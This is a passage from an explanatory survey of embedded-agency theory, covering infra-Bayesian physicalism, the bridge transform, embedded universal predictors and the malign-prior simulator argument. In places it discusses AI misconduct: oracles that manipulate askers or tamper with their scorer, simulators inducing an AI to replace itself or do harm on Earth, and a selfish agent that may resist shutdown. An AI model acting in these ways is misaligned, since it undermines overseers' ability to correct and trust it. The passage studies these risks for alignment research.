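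Erasure does not distinguish an oracle that optimizes only its performance on the current answer from one that optimizes its performance across all its answers. The second might give answers that lead people to ask easier questions later. In the discussion of Dai's post, Hubinger thought such farsighted systems quite plausible, because they might be simpler than systems whose objective stops at an artificial boundary. Dai replied that gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its error, should move away from any setting that sacrifices the current answer for later ones. Christiano said that most algorithms now in use roughly converge on good performance within each episode. Rubi and Johannes also think this result is more likely than not, but know of no way to guarantee it.

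Alex Turner objected that the automatic scorer is a physical machine, so a sufficiently capable oracle could tamper with it. Dai at first thought a simple comparison between a stored answer and an independent label would be hard to attack. Christiano answered that training does not push a model towards tampering, though it might still produce a model with that objective. Dai then distinguished a model whose objective is to make its answer match the label from one whose objective is to make the scorer report a match. The two behave identically until there is a chance to tamper.

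Dai soon saw that the model he preferred could also be dangerous, since it could change the label to match its answer. A safe oracle would have to act as if it had no influence on the label even when it did, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent". Armstrong and O'Rorke's design has no equivalent of BoMAI's memory penalty to favour the safer model, so the choice between models depends on the oracle's prior or on the training method.

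## Physicalist induction and infra-Bayesian physicalism

The designs so far change how a learner uses its hypotheses but mostly keep their form the same. Each hypothesis is still a rule for predicting a stream of data, so one that starts from physics needs a bridge rule to connect it to the data. In naturalized induction, each hypothesis would instead describe the world, and the reasoner would use that description to work out where it is and what it should observe.

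### What a standard predictor leaves out

Kosoy told Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of his podcast, that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI alignment, seems to have coined the term. In the standard picture, the predictor receives data from the world but does its computation outside it. The predictor therefore has no natural way to represent the fact that somebody built it or could modify or destroy it.

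A 2013 discussion of the problem used a toy reasoner called Cai, which sees a sequence of colours: cyan, magenta and yellow. Cai supposes that it is the black tile at the centre of a three-by-three grid whose tiles change shade by fixed laws, and that the colours show the states of its four neighbours. Two hypotheses fit the colours so far:

- Black tiles look cyan, white ones yellow and grey ones magenta. The laws that change the tiles are complicated and have exceptions.
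- The colours work the same way, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan. The only law is that neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades.

The first has the simpler bridge rule and the second has the simpler physics, and they predict different colours from now on. A reasoner therefore has to weigh the two kinds of complexity against each other. If complicated bridge rules carried no penalty, the universe could be a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each of its atoms to some experience. If only the simplest bridge rules were allowed, the world would have to consist of objects shaped like the reasoner's own experiences.

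A single fixed bridge rule may not solve the problem, because designers aren't certain how the reasoner's hardware produces its data, and the hardware may change. Cai's picture of the world also can't account for Cai's reasoning, which is far too complicated to happen inside one black tile. Either the reasoning happens outside the grid or the world is more complex than Cai thinks.

Kosoy gave Filan two examples of the strange beliefs that can result. In the first, someone throws a towel over an AI system's camera. "Every pixel is black" is a very simple event in the data, so a hypothesis in which the laws of physics change whenever that happens is only slightly longer than one in which they don't. A physicist would find the first hypothesis absurd, because nothing in physics singles out that camera. The second example is that we count it in favour of the theory of evolution that it explains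 why we exist, but a standard predictor takes its own existence for granted, so it gives a theory no credit for explaining it.

Kosoy and her collaborator Alexander Appel argue that a long hypothesis can add far more to an acting agent's losses than to a predictor's. An agent that has to find a 20-bit password by trial and error may need about a million attempts, and each further bit doubles that number. They are responding to a possible defense of universal induction, that a thousand-bit bridge rule adds at most about a thousand bits to a predictor's loss, which the predictor would soon make up.

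In 2021 Kosoy and Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a formal theory of naturalized induction. Its hypotheses describe the universe from what Kosoy calls a bird's-eye view. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in the described universe where that code is running. The agent should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there.

### Sets of distributions and worst cases

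An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives every event a single probability. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning that the set contains every weighted average of its members. The hypothesis assigns no probabilities to which member is right, which is called Knightian uncertainty.

The agent judges each plan by the member of the set under which that plan does worst, and chooses the plan with the best worst case. Suppose an urn gives a red ball with a probability somewhere between 0.2 and 0.7. A bet that pays 10 points on red has a worst-case expected value of 2, and a bet that pays 10 on any other colour has a worst-case expected value of 3, so the agent prefers a certain 4 points to either bet. An agent that used the midpoint probability, 0.45, would value the second bet at 5.5 and choose it over the certain 4 points.

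Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also plans for the worst case, but it takes the worst of several leading world-models, each of which gives definite probabilities. A single infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some probabilities unspecified.

When Filan asked what an agent would lose by averaging over the set of distributions, Kosoy gave the example of a sequence of bits in which only the even positions follow a pattern. A Bayesian might treat the odd bits as fair coin tosses. If a third of them are ones, none of the Bayesian's hypotheses is correct, and it may fail to learn the pattern in the even bits. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can state the pattern and allow every possible distribution for the odd bits. As long as the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected reward is at least the worst case it calculated.

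A reasoner that is part of the world must always leave some questions open, because it can't hold a complete description of something larger than itself.

Kosoy and Appel make two technical changes. They measure outcomes by loss, so the agent minimises its largest expected loss. They also let the set contain "contributions", which are like probability distributions except that the total may be less than one. They need contributions because one step of their construction deletes some probability. If a contribution is in the set, so is every smaller one, including the one that is zero everywhere.

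### A joint belief about computations and physics

A hypothesis in infra-Bayesian physicalism covers two subjects at once. The first is what programs output. Let $R$ be a finite set of programs and $\Sigma$ the set of possible outputs. Then

$$\Gamma=\Sigma^R$$

is the set of all ways to assign an output to every program. With three programs that each output one bit, $\Gamma$ has eight members. Only one assignment can be correct, but a reasoner with limited time won't know which.

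Some programs never halt, so they have no output to assign. Kosoy told Filan that this turned out not to matter. The reasoner can pretend that such a program has an output, because it will never see evidence about what the output is.

The second subject is physics, represented by a set $\Phi$ of possible physical states, where one state can be the universe's whole history. Each hypothesis has its own $\Phi$, so one can describe the world in terms of particles and another in terms of fields. A hypothesis $\Theta$ is a set of contributions over pairs $(y,x)$, where $y$ is an assignment of outputs from $\Gamma$ and $x$ is a physical state from $\Phi$.

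The pairs matter because the two subjects are connected. Suppose a computer is about to display the result of a long calculation. The reasoner doesn't know the result or what number will appear on the screen, but it is sure that they will match. Kosoy calls this connection entanglement, and her theory uses it to determine which programs the universe is running.

Filan asked how much work it takes to specify this entanglement. Kosoy answered that the prior should start with every possible kind of entanglement, including none, and that the agent's evidence would narrow them down. She wants the prior to favour simple hypotheses, but she and Appel did not define such a prior. She suggested adapting Solomonoff's construction by giving each program access to an oracle (an outside source of answers that the program can't compute) and treating the oracle's answers as the source of Knightian uncertainty.

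The answer does not count the bits a useful hypothesis needs to describe how the universe's history would differ if the agent's program had a different output. Suppose a hypothesis instead computes one fixed history, atom by atom, and leaves the agent's output open. Nothing in that history would change with the output, so by the definition below the hypothesis would not imply that the universe runs the agent. Nobody can say how many bits that description takes until the prior is defined.

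### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes a hypothesis about outputs and physics and determines which facts about outputs the physical world reveals. It adds to each pair $(y,x)$ the set $\alpha$ of output assignments that the physical facts leave open. If program $r$ outputs 1 in every assignment in $\alpha$, the physical world settles that output, and Kosoy and Appel say that the universe runs $r$.

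The transform of $\Theta$, written $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$, is itself a set of contributions. A contribution $\theta$ over triples $(y,\alpha,x)$ belongs to it if and only if two conditions hold:

1. $\theta$ gives weight only to triples in which $y\in\alpha$.
2. For every function $s:\Gamma\to\Gamma$, the contribution

$$\theta_s(y',x)=\sum_{\substack{(y,\alpha):\ s(y)=y',\\ y'\in\alpha}}\theta(y,\alpha,x)$$

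belongs to $\Theta$.

The first condition requires the actual outputs to be among those that the physical facts leave open. The second tests whether the facts really leave them open. For every rule $s$ that replaces one assignment of outputs with another, the test applies $s$ without changing $\alpha$ or the physical state, deletes any weight whose new outputs are not in $\alpha$, and then discards $\alpha$. The original hypothesis must allow whatever remains.

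So if $\alpha$ leaves two outputs open, the hypothesis has to allow the same physical state with either output. Kosoy explained the idea to Filan using counterfactuals. We imagine that a program outputs 0, then that it outputs 1, and compare the physical worlds the hypothesis predicts. If the two worlds are completely different, the universe is running the program, but if they are the same, we can't be sure that it is.

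### One program and one physical bit

The smallest example has a one-bit physical world and one program with a one-bit output. There are two possible outputs, so $\Gamma=\{0,1\}$, and four functions $s$ to check: keep the output, flip it, set it to 0, or set it to 1.

Two example hypotheses both leave the output completely open. In the first, the physical bit copies the output, so the allowed pairs of output and bit are $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. In the second, the bit is always 0, so the allowed pairs are $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. Each hypothesis contains every contribution that gives weight only to its allowed pairs.

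Suppose the output and the bit are both 0. The set $\alpha$ can be $\{0\}$, meaning physics determines the output and the program is running, or $\{0,1\}$, meaning physics does not determine the output. The table shows what each function does to the pair.

| Hypothesis | $\alpha$ | Keep | Swap | Set to 0 | Set to 1 | In the transform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit copies output | $\{0\}$ | (0,0) | deleted | (0,0) | deleted | Yes |
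| Bit copies output | $\{0,1\}$ | (0,0) | (1,0), not allowed | (0,0) | (1,0), not allowed | No |
| Bit is always 0 | $\{0\}$ | (0,0) | deleted | (0,0) | deleted | Yes |
| Bit is always 0 | $\{0,1\}$ | (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,0) | (1,0) | Yes |

Deleted weight causes no trouble, because every hypothesis contains the zero contribution.

When the bit copies the output, only $\alpha=\{0\}$ passes the check for an output of 0, and only $\alpha=\{1\}$ passes for an output of 1. No mixture can give any weight to $\{0,1\}$ either, because setting the output to 0 or to 1 would turn some of that weight into a forbidden pair. The transform therefore implies that the universe runs the program.

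When the bit is constant, both choices of $\alpha$ pass. The transform allows both a world that doesn't run the program and one that does.

Kosoy and Appel designed the transform so that it can establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't. They want a more detailed description of the world to narrow the agent's uncertainty without ever contradicting what it believed before. A description in terms of tables and chairs might show no trace of a program that a closer look at the atoms would reveal, so an agent that ruled the program out from the first description could be contradicted by the second.

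Intermediate cases give probabilities. Suppose the bit matches the output 90% of the time. An output of 0 then gives a physical 0 with probability 0.9, and an output of 1 gives a physical 0 with probability 0.1. The two distributions share 0.1 of their weight on each value of the bit, or 0.2 in total. Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap is the largest probability that the program is not running:

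$$1-d_{TV}=1-0.8=0.2,$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions.

Physical facts can also show how several programs' outputs are related without showing what any of the outputs is. For example, a physical bit might be 1 if two programs have the same output and 0 otherwise. If the bit is 1, both programs could output 0 or both could output 1.

### Why one probability distribution is not enough

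The transform requires hypotheses that leave the output open. Kosoy says that with ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, the transform implies "more or less" that all programs are always running.

The clearest case is a program whose output is certain under the hypothesis. Suppose the program adds 2 and 2, and the hypothesis assigns probability 1 to the output 4. If $\alpha$ also included 5, changing the output to 5 would produce a pair that the hypothesis rules out. So $\alpha$ can't include 5, and the universe counts as running the program whatever the physical world looks like.

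A hypothesis that is unsure of the output, but gives it definite probabilities, has nearly the same problem. Take the constant physical bit again, and suppose the hypothesis gives each output a probability of exactly one half. Consider a full probability distribution in the transform that gives weight $u$ to $\alpha=\{0,1\}$, weight $a$ to $\alpha=\{0\}$ and weight $b$ to $\alpha=\{1\}$. Setting the output to 0 moves all of $u$ to that output and keeps $a$, but the hypothesis allows at most one half there. Setting it to 1 does the same with $u$ and $b$. So

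$$u+a\le\tfrac12,\qquad u+b\le\tfrac12.$$

Adding these gives $2u+a+b\le1$. Since $u+a+b=1$, $u$ must be zero. The universe therefore counts as running the program even though the only physical bit never changes.

The qualification "more or less" matters because a contribution with a total weight of only one half can still put all of that weight on $\{0,1\}$. Complete Knightian uncertainty removes the limit of one half, because the hypothesis then allows any probability for an output of 0, including 1. A full distribution can therefore put all its weight on $\{0,1\}$ and pass every test.

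Definite probabilities also break the agent's reasoning about its own choices. To consider an action, the agent keeps only the contributions in which its program outputs that action. If a hypothesis assigns probability 1 to the program outputting 0, the only contribution left for an output of 1 is zero everywhere, and its expected loss is zero. If losses can't be negative, the agent would give the best possible rating to an action it is sure it won't take. Kosoy calls this result "Nirvana". To compare its actions sensibly, the agent has to leave its own output open.

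### Finding the agent by its program

The agent's source code is a program, $G$, that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. $G(h)$ is the computation that runs this program on history $h$. If the universe runs $G(h)$, it contains the agent with the history $h$. This serves as a bridge rule, because the agent can use it to determine which observations a hypothesis predicts.

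Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent considers what its program could output after seeing a red room, such as raising its left hand or its right. If the hypothesis predicts different physical worlds for the two outputs, then under that hypothesis the universe runs the agent's program with "red room" as input, so the hypothesis predicts a red room. If the worlds are the same, it makes no such prediction.

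The method requires the agent to know its own source code. Kosoy does not consider this a serious obstacle, because a standard technique called quining lets a program access its own text.

What matters is whether the universe runs $G(h)$, perhaps with some probability, and not how many copies of the agent there are. Kosoy thinks this is right because nobody can say where one copy ends and another begins. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies, but the count is less clear if they stand side by side, or if one machine calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. Copies with different histories count separately, so a hypothesis can predict that the agent will see a red room and also that it will see a green one.

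### Judging a policy

The agent chooses a complete policy in advance, which specifies an action for every history it might have, rather than updating its beliefs after each observation. Observations still have an effect, because the agent's action after history $h$ matters most under hypotheses in which the universe runs $G(h)$.

To evaluate a policy $\pi$, the agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately, discards the physical states and averages the results using its prior. It then keeps only the contributions in which its program behaves as $\pi$ requires, and finds the largest expected loss among them:

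$$L_{\text{pol}}(\pi)=\max\left\{\theta(L)\ :\ \theta\in\mathrm{Br},\ \theta\text{ gives weight only to }C^\pi\right\}.$$

Here $\mathrm{Br}$ is the averaged transform, $\theta(L)$ is the expected loss under $\theta$, and $C^\pi$ is the set of pairs $(y,\alpha)$ consistent with the policy.

It matters whether the agent averages hypotheses before or after applying the transform. Suppose one hypothesis has a physical bit that always equals the program's output, and another has a bit that is always the opposite. Both imply that the universe runs the program. If the agent averaged them with equal weight before applying the transform, the bit would be equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the output was, and the evidence that the program is running would be lost.

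The one-bit example can now represent a decision. Suppose the program is the agent, its only choice is to output 0 or 1, and the physical bit is a lamp. If the universe runs the agent, the loss is 0 when the agent outputs 1 and 0.6 when it outputs 0. If the universe doesn't run the agent, the loss is 1.

| Hypothesis | Largest loss if the agent outputs 1 | Largest loss if it outputs 0 |
|---|---|---|
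| Lamp copies output | 0 | 0.6 |
| Lamp is always off | 1 | 1 |
| Equal prior on both | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The agent outputs 1 only because of the first hypothesis. The second adds the same amount to both policies, so it doesn't affect the choice. Kosoy told Filan that an agent can more or less ignore a universe in which it doesn't exist. A universe that runs the agent with every possible history also has little influence in typical cases, because everything happens there whatever the agent does.

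The definition of $C^\pi$ takes some care when the agent has a past. The simplest version would require the program to follow $\pi$ on every history. But someone could run the agent's program with fabricated memories, and the agent would then have to take responsibility for what it does in situations that never arose. Kosoy and Appel object that an agent can't learn anything if it can't trust its memory. They therefore require the program to follow $\pi$ only on histories that pass two tests:

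- For every earlier action in the history, the physical facts settle that the agent's program really does choose that action at that point.
- The history is consistent with the outputs of other programs. For example, if the agent remembers using a computer to run a program, the remembered result must be the program's actual output.

They call this version "fair" but regard it as tentative. Their only result in its favour at the time was that $C^\pi$ doesn't depend on what the policy would do after a history containing actions it would never have taken.

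### What the loss function takes as input

The loss in AIXI's framework depends only on the agent's observations and actions. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, it depends on the pair $(y,\alpha)$, where $y$ is the outputs of programs and $\alpha$ is the facts about those outputs that physics reveals. The loss doesn't depend directly on the physical state.

Defining the loss on physical states would be a problem even for an agent that cares about physical things, because each hypothesis has its own set of states and a loss defined on one set would be meaningless on another. An agent designed to make paperclips might find that quantum fields describe the world better than paperclips do, and would then need a rule for finding paperclips among the fields. That rule would be another bridge rule, with the same problems as the first.

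Kosoy and Appel instead attach value to computations. A selfish agent cares about its own experiences, so its loss depends on which histories the universe runs its program on. An agent that wants to maximize gliders, the small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life, cares whether the universe runs the program that calculates how they develop. To build an agent that wants diamonds, designers would first choose a theory of physics in which "diamond" is defined. A history that contains diamonds then counts as real if the universe runs the calculation that produces it.

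The agent can therefore care about things it never observes. The method covers theories of physics that leave some events undetermined, but Kosoy and Appel had not worked out how to apply it to theories that give those events probabilities. The original version also restricts the agent's preferences through the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make an outcome worse.

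### What Kosoy and Appel proved

Most of their theorems concern the transform itself and are proved only for finite sets. The transform always exists, and ignoring $\alpha$ in the result gives back the original hypothesis, so the transform never changes what the agent believes about outputs and physics.

They also check the theory against worlds with a sharp boundary between agent and environment, where a selfish physicalist agent should behave like an ordinary one. They prove that in these worlds the universe runs the agent's program on exactly the histories that occur, and that each policy has the same loss as in the ordinary framework. The proof requires that nothing in the world depends on what the agent would do in situations that never arise, and that the agent can't use its computer to simulate itself in such situations. Without these conditions the two frameworks differ, because a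 selfish physicalist agent expects to experience any simulation of itself.

Kosoy and Appel define a score for how well a program does by this standard. The score is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that a policy drawn at random from a fixed distribution does at least as well as the program's own policy. A program scores 10 bits if only one policy in 1,024 does at least as well. No program can have an infinite score, so there is no obvious physicalist equivalent of AIXI. Kosoy and Appel expect programs with arbitrarily high scores to exist once the theory covers unlimited time.

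Kosoy and Appel had not proved that a physicalist agent learns. They hoped for a theorem that limits how much worse the agent does than if it had known the true hypothesis from the start, at least when an experiment could reveal that hypothesis with little loss. The expected gain in learning speed from hypotheses that don't need to specify bridge rules is therefore still a conjecture, as is the benefit they claim against simulators.

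In the towel example, physics could still change under a physicalist hypothesis when the camera goes black, but the hypothesis would have to identify the camera in physical terms or refer to the agent's program. Kosoy and Appel estimate that the simplest way to do this adds about as much complexity as the agent's own source code. For a standard predictor, the same hypothesis needs only a few more bits.

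### An agent that predicts its own actions

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) also try to make the agent part of the world it models, but they take a different approach and focus mainly on agents that have to predict one another. They replace AIXI's world-models, which take the agent's action as given, with "universes" that predict the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards.

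Formally, a universe $\lambda$ gives a probability to every possible history,

$$\lambda(a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots a_te_t),$$

where $a_k$ is the agent's action at step $k$ and $e_k$ is the observation and reward that follow it. The agent keeps a Bayes mixture over universes and updates it after its own actions as well as after its observations. It evaluates an action by asking what it should expect to happen given that it takes that action.

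This can change what the agent does when it meets a copy of itself. Suppose two identical agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed always does better by defecting. Suppose instead an agent gives half its weight to a universe where both cooperate and half to one where both defect. Learning its own choice would rule out one of these universes, so it expects 3 points from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates.

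A universal prior gives more weight to beliefs of this kind, because a program for a universe with two similar agents needs to describe their shared code only once. Suppose the agent's policy and its environment each take 1,000 bits to describe separately, but a single program for both takes only 1,050. Meulemans and colleagues informally estimate the strength of the prior's connection between the two as the 950 bits saved, up to a constant. They prove that the connection can be arbitrarily strong under any universal prior of this type.

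They also address a technical problem with self-prediction. A planner that uses a universal prior is uncomputable, so it isn't among the computable universes it considers, and the standard guarantee that its predictions will become accurate does not apply. They construct a larger class of universes whose programs can consult an oracle, and show that this class contains close approximations to the agent itself. The oracle must give consistent answers about programs that consult it. Agents that predict one another must all share the same oracle, and no computer could run it exactly.

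But a universe in this framework is still a probability distribution over one agent's data. When several agents share a world, Meulemans and colleagues get this distribution by combining the shared environment with the other agents' policies and summing over everything the agent itself doesn't see. The agent's hypotheses are therefore about its own history. The program that generates this history can contain the larger world, as it can in ordinary universal induction.

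The framework therefore adds the agent's actions to the data stream but doesn't replace the stream with a description of the world. A program that simulates physics still needs a bridge rule, which now has to locate the agent's actions as well as its observations, so simulators could still exploit this weakness.

The two theories also represent the agent's choice differently. Kosoy and Appel leave the output of the agent's program open and consider each possible output. Meulemans and colleagues give the agent's actions definite probabilities and treat each action as evidence, which works only if every action has a probability greater than zero. Such an agent can come to believe that any departure from its usual behaviour would be evidence that it lives in a terrible universe. It would then never depart from that behaviour, so it would never find out that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues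 prove that for any deterministic policy and environment, some set of beliefs makes the agent follow that policy.

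## Whether physicalism removes the simulators' advantage

Kosoy and Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism partly as a response to the malign-prior argument. If simulators have an advantage because they offer a shorter bridge rule, they should find it harder to deceive an agent whose hypotheses have no bridge rules. But that conclusion depends on a prior nobody has defined, and the original version of the theory has the serious flaw that its agents cannot prefer a world with less suffering.

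### Kosoy's argument

In 2022 Kosoy explained the argument to Filan, starting with an observer-centred predictor. Such a predictor's hypotheses need bridge rules. Under an ordinary physical hypothesis, it is a coincidence that the predictor receives this machine's data rather than data from a clump of dust in space. The simulation hypothesis explains the coincidence, because the simulators run this AI to attack it, and they can write its data somewhere easy to describe, such as their equivalent of electron spins. Kosoy suggests this might shorten the description by 100 bits, which would make the simulation hypothesis about $10^{30}$ times as likely as the ordinary one.

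In her example of a harmful lie, the simulators make the AI predict that something wonderful will happen if it replaces itself with a different AI, and something horrible if it does not. The AI replaces itself. The next observation refutes the prediction, but by then the new AI is already working for the simulators.

A physicalist hypothesis doesn't need a rule for reading the agent's data, because the bridge transform determines where the agent's program is running. This follows from the definitions. Kosoy infers that simulators therefore lose the advantage they had from a shorter rule, but this is a conjecture, because it compares the weights of hypotheses under a simplicity prior that she and Appel have not defined.

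Kosoy and Appel accept that the attack is still possible against physicalist agents, but expect that malign hypotheses will no longer be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. Methods that let an agent act only when its leading hypotheses agree could then deal with the remaining risk. Under Kosoy's rule for asking for help, the number of questions includes a term that grows with the ratio of malign weight to true weight. A ratio of eight adds only about eight questions, but a ratio of $2^{100}$ makes the rule useless. Kosoy and Appel do not describe a version of the rule for physicalist agents.

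The argument also assumes that the theory can express the true laws of physics, which are quantum-mechanical. Kosoy described to Filan a construction in which every measurable quantity has a definite value. It uses quantum theory's usual rule to set the probabilities for each quantity separately, and leaves the correlations between quantities to Knightian uncertainty. She believed she could prove that the bridge transform then gives the normal quantum predictions, though at the time she had worked through only simple cases in detail.

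### The bit count without a bridge rule

Revising the earlier bit count can show what physicalism would change. The version below is an inference from the theory, not a calculation by Kosoy or Appel. It keeps the invented figures but removes both readout instructions. It also adds an unknown number of bits, $c$ or $d$, to describe how the physical world depends on the output of the agent's program. The bridge transform needs this description to find the agent.

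| What the hypothesis has to specify | Physics | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of the world | 200 bits | 160 bits |
| How the world depends on the agent's output | $c$ bits | $d$ bits |
| The inhabitants try the scheme | none | 20 bits |
| They run this agent's program on this history | none | 200 bits |
| Total | $200+c$ bits | $380+d$ bits |

If $c$ and $d$ are equal, physics leads by 180 bits. In the original count it trailed by 30.

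However, $c$ and $d$ may not be equal. The real agent runs on a chip in a building on Earth. If the physical hypothesis has to point to that chip to specify what the agent's output affects, the pointer could be as long as the old bridge rule. Simulators could run the program on hardware that a shorter pointer could pick out. With $c=250$ and $d=40$, the totals would again be 450 and 420, and the simulators would regain their 30-bit advantage.

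Kosoy and Appel's work on loss functions suggests a way to avoid the pointer. A hypothesis could link each physical event to the program that calculates the event from the laws of physics, without mentioning the agent at all. The agent would have to work out mathematically that the calculation of, say, a robot arm's movements includes the agent's own source code. The agent would use computation to find itself, so the hypothesis wouldn't need extra bits to locate it, and $c$ and $d$ could both be small. But an agent with limited computing power might recognise itself more easily in a world where simulators had made its program easy to find.

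Under physicalism, simulators may also need fewer than 200 bits to choose this agent. In the original count, they had to divide their influence among their targets, because an output channel can carry only one stream of data. A physicalist agent only needs its program to run somewhere in the universe, so simulators can attack many agents at once without reducing their weight on any of them. Attacking a million agents instead of one would save them about 20 bits. Attacking all $2^{200}$ would save the full 200 bits and put them 20 bits ahead, but they would have to simulate about $10^{60}$ environments.

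### Simpler laws and extra copies

Physicalism does not remove any advantage that simulators get from living in a universe with simpler laws. With the figures in the table and $c=d$, this advantage is too small to put them ahead, since they would still be 20 bits behind even if their laws took zero bits to describe. But if describing our own universe took 500 bits instead of 200, they would lead by 120. Nobody knows the true figures well enough to rule this out.

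Running more copies of a physicalist agent's program helps simulators much less. Christiano's quadrillion cameras might help them against an observer-centred predictor, but a quadrillion copies of a physicalist agent with the same history count as one under any prior.

Extra copies do help if each attempt to run the program is likely to fail. If one attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 63%, a gain of about 6 bits. Further attempts add little, since the probability cannot exceed 1.

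Similarly, a physical hypothesis loses influence if its laws make the agent's existence unlikely. If the chance of anyone building this agent under those laws were one in a thousand, the hypothesis would lose about 10 bits. Hypotheses gain influence by predicting the agent's existence, which Kosoy and Appel count as a merit of the theory, but this could also favour simulators who set out to run the agent. The table leaves out this effect by assuming, as the original count did, that the physical hypothesis predicts the data with certainty.

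### When the agent is right that it has simulated copies

Suppose an AI on Earth concludes that its world is a simulation whose creators will reward it for some action. If no such creators exist, the AI is wrong about where it is. But if the universe does contain simulators who run the same program on the same history, the AI would be right to believe that it has copies in simulations.

In the second case, a physicalist agent's program has one output, which takes effect both on Earth and in the simulation. The agent evaluates that output by its effects in both places, so it doesn't have to decide which copy it is.

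The simulators could therefore influence the agent without deceiving it. Kosoy and Appel propose a loss function for selfish agents in which the best-off copy determines the loss. Suppose the simulators want the agent to do something harmful on Earth, and they reward the simulated copy if it obeys:

| Action | Loss on Earth | Loss in the simulation | Loss the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the simulators | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
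| Refuse | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The agent obeys. This example is an inference from Kosoy and Appel's definition, and the numbers are invented. A better prior would not change the result, because the agent already has accurate beliefs. A different loss function might change it, and Kosoy and Appel describe this one as somewhat arbitrary.

Simulators could also bribe agents that care about others. Kosoy told Filan that her theory treats a thing and a simulation of it as equally valuable. For example, an agent's preferences could not distinguish a quantum universe that simulates a classical one from a classical universe that simulates a quantum one. Simulators could therefore offer to simulate happy people in exchange for cooperation from an agent that values them.

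Kosoy thinks physicalism is important for understanding this kind of bargaining, called acausal bargaining. In her example, two agents live in separate universes. One likes apples but lives in a climate that suits bananas better, and the other has the opposite problem. They can never communicate, but if each can work out what the other wants, both can benefit by growing the fruit the other likes. This requires each agent to care about fruit in a universe it will never see. A physicalist prior would affect how seriously an agent takes the other universe, but it would not determine which bargains the agent should accept.

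### Whether an AI and its user would agree

Kosoy hopes to use an agreement theorem to exclude false beliefs about simulation. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior must agree on the probability of an event if their probabilities for it are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

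Observer-centred agents do not really share a prior, since each one's prior concerns its own stream of data. An AI could conclude that it is in a simulation while its user, with the same evidence, has no reason to. Kosoy told Filan that she sees the malign-prior attack as this kind of failure to agree. She conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would agree, because none gives its own viewpoint a special role.

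One obstacle is that a universe counts as running any calculation whose result the hypothesis takes as certain, so two agents that know different theorems might disagree about which programs it runs. Kosoy and Appel reply that the agents are part of the universe. Once one of them learns a theorem, its memory contains a physical record of it, and another agent that knows this should agree that the physical world reveals the theorem. They have not turned this reply into a formal result.

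An agent and its user could also agree and both be wrong. In later notes, Kosoy describes a "transcartesian" agent, which treats its user rather than itself as the special observer. Its hypotheses need a bridge rule for the user's data, so it might accept a simulation hypothesis that a physicalist agent would reject. Kosoy does not consider this an alignment problem, because the same hypothesis would be compelling to the user. That seems a good answer to the worry that an AI will adopt beliefs its user has no reason to share. But if the shared belief is false, simulators can still use it to cause an irreversible mistake.

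### Whether ordinary learners could discover physicalism

A defender of universal induction could object that AIXI's prior already includes every computable hypothesis, so AIXI should eventually learn physicalist reasoning if it works better. Kosoy and Appel reply that a physicalist hypothesis has to refer to the agent's source code. No finite hypothesis could do this for AIXI, which is uncomputable and so has no finite source code. They also argue that highly intelligent computable agents need long programs, at least when intelligence is measured using a universal prior. Such agents would therefore give physicalism little weight at first and need a great deal of data to learn it.

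Kosoy later qualified this reply, saying that an agent that can use a computer might be able to run a short version of its own program. In the toy example she gave Filan, AIXI has a computer with a halting oracle, a device that can determine whether a given program will ever stop. That computer could run AIXI as a short program, which would give AIXI a finite way to refer to itself in a physicalist hypothesis.

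Kosoy was still unsure about the implications. If some ordinary learners discover physicalism by themselves, they may be less vulnerable to simulators than the original argument suggests. She thinks that starting with physicalism would still have advantages, and that researchers would need the theory anyway to understand what such learners end up believing. But a learner that discovers physicalism late might encounter a malign hypothesis first.

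### The monotonicity principle

Under the original bridge transform, an agent can never be sure that a program isn't running. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it gains nothing by wanting a program not to run.

Suppose the agent can press a button to switch off a computer that is simulating a person in pain. The designers assign a loss of 0.9 if the simulation runs and 0.5 if it doesn't. If the agent leaves the computer on, its loss is 0.9. If it presses the button, its worst-case loss is also 0.9, because the simulation might still be running somewhere the agent can't detect, so it has no reason to press the button.

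Kosoy and Appel prove that this happens with every loss function. Recall that $\alpha$ is the set of output assignments that physics leaves open, so a smaller $\alpha$ means that physics settles more computations. The agent acts as though its designers had replaced the loss $L$ with

$$L^{\max}(y,\alpha)=\max_{\alpha'\subseteq\alpha,\;y\in\alpha'}L(y,\alpha'),$$

which is the largest loss that could result if more computations were running. They therefore require the loss function to satisfy the monotonicity principle from the start:

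$$L(y,\alpha')\le L(y,\alpha)\quad\text{whenever }\alpha'\subseteq\alpha.$$

Running more computations can never make an outcome worse. Kosoy illustrates this with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. The agent may prefer red to green, but having both experiences must be the best outcome and having neither must be the worst.

The principle conflicts with ordinary preferences. Most people would say that adding a life of unrelieved agony makes the world worse, and many can imagine a future worse than no future at all. A monotonic agent can prefer a happy life to a miserable one when it has to choose between them, but it can never count adding the miserable life as a loss, and it must always rank the destruction of everything it values as the worst possible outcome. For a selfish agent, the worst outcome is death, and Kosoy and Appel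 note that this could make the agent resist being shut down.

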